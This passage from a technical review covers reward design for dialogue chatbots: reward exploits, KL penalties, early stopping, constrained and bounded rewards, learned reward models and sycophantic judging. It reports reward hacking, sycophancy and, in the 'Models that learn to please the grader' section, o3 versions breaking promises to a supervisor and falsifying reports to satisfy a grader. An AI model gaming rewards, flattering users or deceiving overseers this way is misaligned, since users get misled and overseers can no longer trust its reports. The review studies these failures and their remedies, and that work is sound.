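| Plausibility, by human judges (1–5) | 3.33 | 3.50 |

The combined reward improved consistency without making the replies less plausible, but the sample is small, because seven opinions on the same reply are not independent tests. The classifier agreed with people about the direction of each change. Although it had been 93.6% accurate on a test set of labelled sentence pairs, it found only about a tenth as many contradictions in the chatbot's replies as people did. The reward therefore evidently failed to penalise most of those that people noticed.

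Because the judges rated single replies, the test could not detect a chatbot that keeps returning to the same fact. It could also miss benefits, as single-reply ratings did for the 2016 reward by Li and colleagues, which showed its clearest gains in whole conversations. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025) adds that single-turn tests can't capture inconsistency or errors that accumulate over a conversation. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) replaces one turn at a time in a fixed conversation. This makes models easy to compare but excludes how people adapt to a chatbot, which the paper leaves to live studies.

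Conversations in live studies can also be short. Discussions in the user studies reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) averaged 3.41 exchanges, which may be too few for a loop or an annoying habit to emerge. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) calls judging the quality of a whole multi-turn conversation an open problem. Designers should at least make test conversations longer than those used in training, since a reward that covers only five turns does not penalise bad responses on the tenth.

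People can also reward the wrong things when they rate replies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that raters judge assertive replies to be more factual than they are. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, warns that some voters may not read both replies carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people chose the longer reply in 60.2% of comparisons. Longer replies may also contain more useful information, so this figure doesn't measure bias alone.

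Agreement with the user is harder to separate from quality. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, in both hypothetical situations and live conversations. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, participants felt less respected by an objective chatbot than by an ordinary or a sycophantic one.

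*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that ratings generally rose as replies became more supportive, peaked at balanced support, and in most conditions fell once replies became openly flattering. The main risk in a human test is therefore a policy that learns to be slightly too agreeable. Asking users separately about accuracy and enjoyment helps, but designers also need to check the facts independently, because users may not know when a pleasant answer is wrong.

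Replacing people with a language model doesn't solve these problems. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), model judges chose sycophantic replies about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. In *PRIMEAPE*, model judges chose the longer reply in 64.9% of comparisons, more often than people did. *DSArena* (2026) tested three recent models as judges of data analysis, and each matched human votes only about two-thirds of the time.

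Model judges can extend a small human test if the designer first measures how well they agree with people on the same conversations. The designer should also run each comparison with the replies in both orders, because the judges in *PRIMEAPE* gave the same verdict in only 64.8% of cases when the two replies were swapped.

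## Limiting the damage

When tests show that a reward is failing, a designer can limit how far the policy moves, stop training earlier, change how each term counts, or replace the terms with a reward learned from people. These remedies address different failures, so the designer needs to know which failure is occurring.

### Staying close to the starting model

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, tested the KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to the model it started from, on chatbots with a seven-term reward. They put more than 40 dialogue models on a website, recorded 14,232 exchanges with users, and trained new policies on this fixed record. Such training is especially prone to exploits because a policy can overestimate the value of replies that rarely occur in the record, and training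 never tests those replies on users.

Five of the terms scored the user's side of the conversation: positive sentiment, improvement in sentiment, laughter (counted as occurrences of "ha"), number of words typed and conversation length. The other two scored the bot's reply for similarity in meaning to the user's message and for asking a question. All seven weights were between 0.12 and 0.16.

Without the penalty, the policy asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, which produced lines such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it kept to plausible English and became more polite and cheerful. Crowdworkers chatted with each bot for at least three turns and rated five qualities from 1 to 7:

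| Training | Quality | Fluency | Relatedness | Total of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.87 | 2.36 | 1.91 | 11.91 |
| KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 2.38 | 13.98 |
| KL penalty, with more cautious estimates of future reward | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.31 | 14.67 |

In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues compare the trained policies with the model they started from. The trained policies drew more positive reactions from users but did not get better quality ratings. The penalty therefore prevented most of the harm, but Jaques and colleagues suggest that their reward terms did not cover everything that makes a good conversation.

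They also trained a policy on each term alone, with the penalty in place. The policy trained on similarity to the user's message had the lowest total, 12.43. The one trained on user sentiment had the highest, 15.40, which is more than any policy trained on all seven terms scored. The margins of error are about 1.5 points or more, so this is only a hint that the weaker terms diluted the best one.

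### Why the penalty may only delay an exploit

With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model produces an exploit a millionth as often as a good reply, and the exploit's reward is higher by 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the ratio of exploits to good replies rises by a factor of about 22,000, to one exploit for every 45 good replies. If $\beta$ is 0.05, there are about 485 exploits for every good reply. A small change in the penalty can therefore determine whether the exploit takes over. Training takes time to reach the best policy, so a short run can look safe under either setting.

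In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) saw such delays when they trained language models on a reward model with a small KL penalty. A 2-billion-parameter model began to exploit the reward after about 10,000 steps, and a 9-billion-parameter model after about 1,500. The larger model's win rate against the supervised model later fell to zero. A stronger penalty did help in another experiment, where raising its coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate.

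The KL penalty is weakest against rare, huge errors in the scorer. Suppose the reference model gives a certain reply one time in a million, and the scorer overrates it by 1,000 points. A policy that gives this reply 1% of the time raises its average reward by 10, while its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.08. This is why Kwa and colleagues concluded that the penalty does not solve the problem when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed.

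### Deciding when to stop

A designer can also end training before quality falls. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop, using the same small artificial tasks in which they measured how often Goodhart's law applied. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies, and the difference between the proxy and the true reward is the angle $\theta$ between their directions.

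Training at first moves straight in the proxy's direction. But the frequencies have limits (none can be negative, for example), and when the policy reaches a limit it has to turn and move along it. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction. If the path is at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward is at most $\varphi + \theta$. The true reward is certain to rise as long as this sum is below 90°. The rule is therefore to stop when

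$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{change in policy}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

where $\lVert R \rVert$ is the gain per unit of change when the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction. If $\theta$ is 30°, training stops once the proxy rises less than half as fast as that.

The rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task. This is because the rule stops early enough for the worst true reward within the angle, and the actual one usually allows more optimisation. The guarantee also fails if the designer underestimates $\theta$. The rule doesn't transfer directly to dialogue, because nobody can list the frequency of every reply a chatbot might give. It is still a reason to distrust the late part of a run, when the policy changes a great deal for little extra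 reward.

Choosing when to stop training is harder with a combined reward because its terms may stop being useful at different times. Stopping when the first term is no longer useful gives up any improvement the others could still bring.

### Holding each term at its own level

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, replaced fixed weights with a target level for each reward. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line in everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured word overlap with the recorded human reply, with credit for synonyms. The other was 1 if the reply had the same intent as the recorded one, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise.

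They first trained policies on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and tracked a separate evaluation score. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased. They then fitted a surface to all these measurements, giving the evaluation score as a function of the two rewards. The surface peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. These levels differed from the best levels found for each reward separately, because the rewards are correlated and the best level for one depends on the level of the other. Policies trained to the joint levels did better than policies trained to the separate ones.

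The last step was to train a policy that stays as close as possible to the starting model $\pi_0$ while its average score on each term, $\bar r_i$, equals the target level $\ell_i$. Each term gets a weight $\mu_i$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu}\; -\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \sum_i \mu_i\,(\bar r_i - \ell_i)$$

The training program alternates between improving the policy under the current weights and updating the weights:

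$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i + \eta\,(\ell_i - \bar r_i)$$

Suppose the step size $\eta$ is 2 and the target for intent is 0.48. While the average is 0.40, the weight rises by 0.16 at each update. If the average overshoots and stays at 0.50, the weight falls by 0.04 at each update and eventually becomes negative. The policy then loses reward for matching intent more often. The adaptive weights in AMRP are always positive, so they can't penalise the policy in this way.

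Moskovitz and colleagues also tried requiring each score to be at least its target, and maximising the weighted sum while keeping each score at or below its target. Holding the scores exactly at their targets worked best, slightly ahead of the "at least" version, which let the intent score rise too high. The "at most" version was unstable and did less well. Setting the targets 10% too low gave faster early progress but a lower final result. With targets 10% too high, the policy kept increasing rewards after this had stopped being useful.

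The constrained policies and an ordinary weighted sum each had ten preliminary runs for tuning, so the comparison was fair. The constrained policies scored higher on the evaluation measure. When the researchers trained three times as long, the constrained policy was also more stable, even though the weighted sum had a KL penalty. The weights in the sum suited only the training time they had been tuned for.

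All of this depends on a trusted measure to locate the levels. Here the measure was an average of three word-overlap scores and three measures of variety. The researchers chose it because pushing either reward too far lowers it, not because it models human judgement. The experiment shows that the method can hold a score at a useful level once that level is known, but not that people would prefer the resulting chatbot. The researchers also tried to reduce the number of runs with a search procedure that adjusts the targets during a single run of twice the usual length. It got strong results with much less computation, though it sometimes settled on levels that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

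A policy can also satisfy a constraint on an average while giving bad replies. In the earlier example of the would-be dog owner, the helpful reply had a topic score of 0.60. A policy that echoes the user 57% of the time and otherwise answers "That sounds nice" has the same average topic score but never gives the helpful reply.

### Constrained methods since 2025

Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a family of methods that began with Safe RLHF, which maximises a helpfulness score while keeping the average of a separate harm score below a limit. One successor, HC-RLHF (2025), requires the limit to hold with high statistical confidence. Another, RAD (2026), constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of the average, which makes it harder for many harmless replies to mask a few very harmful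 ones. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between helpfulness and harm while the model generates text.

Moskovitz and colleagues' theory also covered only the average of the policies over the course of training. The multipliers and scores could swing widely, so the final policy might be a poor one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives a convergence guarantee for the last policy, in a setting with one main reward and minimum levels for the others. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds multipliers to GRPO, with a method meant to ensure that a larger multiplier enforces its constraint more strongly. This doesn't follow automatically, because GRPO rescales rewards. All of these methods still require the user to choose the right constraint levels.

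### Giving each term diminishing returns

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, stop a very high score on one term from paying for a failure on another by transforming each score before adding:

$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\left(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\right) \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference reply that is good enough on quality $i$. The rewards come from models trained on human comparisons, so $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ estimates the probability that people would prefer the new reply over the reference on that quality. Adding the logs of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum acts as a soft "and". If the judgements are independent, it is the log of the probability that the reply is good on every quality.

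Wang and colleagues compare a reply that is fairly good on two qualities with a reply that is excellent on one and mediocre on the other:

| | Balanced reply | Lopsided reply |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being good on the first quality | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Probability of being good on the second quality | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sum of raw scores | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Sum of transformed scores | −0.21 | −0.81 |

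The raw scores are log-odds, which keep growing as a probability approaches 1, so the lopsided reply can make up its whole deficit before the transformation but not after it. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the raw score but only 0.009 to the transformed one, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.90 adds 0.69 to the transformed score. With a KL penalty of strength 1, training on the transformed sum multiplies the ratio of the balanced reply's probability to the lopsided one's by about 1.8, while training on the raw sum leaves that ratio unchanged.

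The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless in dialogue, then evaluated the results with a larger reward model that they had kept out of training. The transformed sum beat the raw weighted sum at every distance from the starting model. Close to the start, where exploits are rare, the advantage came mainly from the "and" effect. Further away, the raw sum also suffered from exploits. When the researchers trained on one quality at a time, the raw rewards encouraged habits such as formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. The transformation made both much less common.

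If the reference is too low, the term stops rewarding improvement too soon, and if it's too high, the transformation has almost no effect. For helpfulness alone, the researchers used the 85th percentile of replies from the starting model. For harmlessness, they used a stock refusal. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt gave worse results than the raw reward. A designer could apply the same curve to hand-written terms such as topic similarity, but these aren't log-odds, so the sum would no longer have an exact probabilistic meaning.

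### Bounded rewards

The log-sigmoid is bounded above but not below. Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should be bounded on both sides, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. They use the sigmoid itself, $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, which stays between 0 and 1. One of their reasons is that very large rewards destabilise the predictions of the critic, the network that predicts expected reward in PPO.

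They compared several ways of processing a single reward model's score by training a 2-billion-parameter model with each. The table gives length-corrected win rates against the supervised model, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate | Reply length relative to the supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 2.2 |
| Converted to standard units | 0.03% | 3.5 |
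| Clipped to one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.00% | 3.4 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56% | 1.7 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 66.98% | 1.3 |
| Sigmoid | 70.81% | 1.3 |

Converting a score to standard units corrects badly scaled terms, but it did not limit the damage here. Clipping also failed, perhaps because its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the scores. The log-sigmoid did much better than the raw reward but still left the model slightly worse than before training. Wang and colleagues had a better result with another model.

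The sigmoid mainly keeps the policy good for longer during training. Its best checkpoint was not much better than the best one from the raw reward, but the designer is less likely to miss it. In these experiments, win rates were still high when the training reward began to level off, so the levelling can serve as a signal to stop. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic, and one of the four base models tested did not collapse even with the raw reward. To check the AI judges, two of the researchers rated 200 comparisons from a separate dialogue experiment. They preferred the trained policy in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to the AI judge's 68.5%.

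The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, which can be an advantage in combined rewards. Suppose one reply has probabilities of 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99 on three qualities, and another has 0.65 on all three. Adding the sigmoids gives 1.99 and 1.95, so the first reply wins despite failing on one quality. Adding their logs gives −4.6 and −1.3, so the second wins by a wide margin. The log-sigmoid therefore suits qualities that a reply must not fail, while the sigmoid gives steadier training.

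Neither transformation helps against an exploit that scores high on every term, such as the echo in the dog example. Treating each reply's three scores as probabilities and multiplying them gives 0.71 for the echo and only 0.21 for the helpful reply. All six scores are above 0.5, so a hard cap at that level would produce a tie, and a KL penalty would then favour whichever reply is more likely under the reference model. That is an improvement, but selecting the better reply then depends on the reference model rather than the reward.

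### Learning the reward from people

People can reject an echo without first having to define one, which is the main advantage of learning a reward from their judgements. Annotators read two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A reward model, typically a language model with its word-predicting layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, then learns scores that predict those choices:

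$$P(\text{people prefer } a \text{ to } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

If two replies score 3 and 1, for example, the model predicts that 88% of people would choose the first.

Early attempts to train on direct user feedback collected too little of it. Jaques and colleagues gave users buttons for voting on each reply, but users seldom pressed them, and a policy trained on the votes received a total rating of 13.00, well below the 15.40 for the sentiment reward. Collecting comparisons separately from ordinary use solved this. Wang and colleagues used two sets of comparisons, with about 44,000 examples for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Reinforcement learning on a reward model trained on such comparisons, with a KL penalty, became the usual way to train chatbots, including ChatGPT, and largely displaced hand-written conversational reward terms.

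Even so, early versions of ChatGPT were often wordy, hedged too much, repeated phrases and refused reasonable requests. Lambert considers it an open question what causes such faults. The reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences, it may have overfitted its training examples, or the problem may be in how the policy was trained.

Several of the older ideas are also still used in new forms. The KL penalty does most of what a fluency term does. Designers often train separate reward models for different qualities and add them up, so they again have to choose weights. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes one recent system that scores politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety and gives each a weight of 1. Its scorers are learned, but it adds their scores in the same way that Li and colleagues did in 2016.

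### Errors on unfamiliar replies

Reward models are least reliable on replies unlike those in their training data, and optimisation tends to produce such replies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a reward model agreed with a larger "gold" model about which of two replies was better. They agreed 75.91% of the time when the policy's replies used only words that were plausible in the reward model's training data, and 58.10% of the time when the replies did not. Guessing would give 50%. The share of unfamiliar replies grew as training continued.

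An ensemble uses several reward models trained on the same task, in the hope that their scores will differ on exploits. Suppose three models score an exploit 10, 3 and 2, and a good reply 5, 5 and 4. The exploit has the higher average, 5.0 against 4.7, but the good reply gets the higher reward if the reward is the lowest of the three scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied this kind of cautious scoring, including a version that subtracts a penalty when the scores differ. A variant that takes less computation averages the models' parameters to make a single scorer. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, averaging five models this way raised the win rate from 0.10% to 60.67%.

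Ensembles fail when the models share an error. If all of them overrate long replies, even the lowest score for a padded reply is too high. Shared errors are likely when the models are trained on the same comparisons.

Dai and colleagues object that a KL penalty measures distance from the starting model, when it should measure distance from the reward model's training data. A strong penalty therefore rules out good replies that the reward model could have scored reliably. They instead train the reward model to predict the next word in its training data as well as to score replies. When the policy chooses a word that these predictions rule out, training assigns that choice the lowest possible value and leaves the values of other words unchanged. This method prevented over-optimisation better than the methods they compared it with. It probably wouldn't stop echoing or flattering replies, since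 both consist of familiar words.

### Models that learn to please the grader

So far, the policy has found exploits by sampling replies and repeating those that scored well. A more capable model can form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning encourages this. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training.

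Ordinary tests can't detect whether a model acts to please its grader, because such a model behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. A second copy read documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so that the models couldn't imitate an example.

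Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could keep its promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or company leaders as training went on, while their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

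These were coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. They suggest that a model trained mainly on conversations may be most aware of what is rewarded in conversation. The small chatbots in most dialogue-reward experiments were surely incapable of reasoning about a grader, but designers can't assume the same of current models. If a current model learns what a new scorer favours, adding a reward term or replacing the reward model may only lead it to pursue that instead. More varied training examples may not help either, because a model that predicts the grader correctly gets full reward on all of them.

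### Which remedy for which failure

| Failure | Remedies | What they leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled or unnatural replies | KL penalty | Faults of the reference model, and exploits that appear later |
| Quality falls after long training | Early stopping, bounded rewards | Finding the right moment without a trusted measure |
| One term pays for failure on another | Target levels, log-sigmoid terms | Choosing the levels or reference scores |
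| An exploit scores high on every term | A new term, or a reward learned from human comparisons | Exploits that people also like, such as flattery |
| The reward model overrates unfamiliar replies | Ensembles, penalties on unfamiliar words | Errors that the models share, and exploits in familiar words |
| The model tries to please its grader | No established remedy; tests that change its beliefs can detect it | Removing the tendency |
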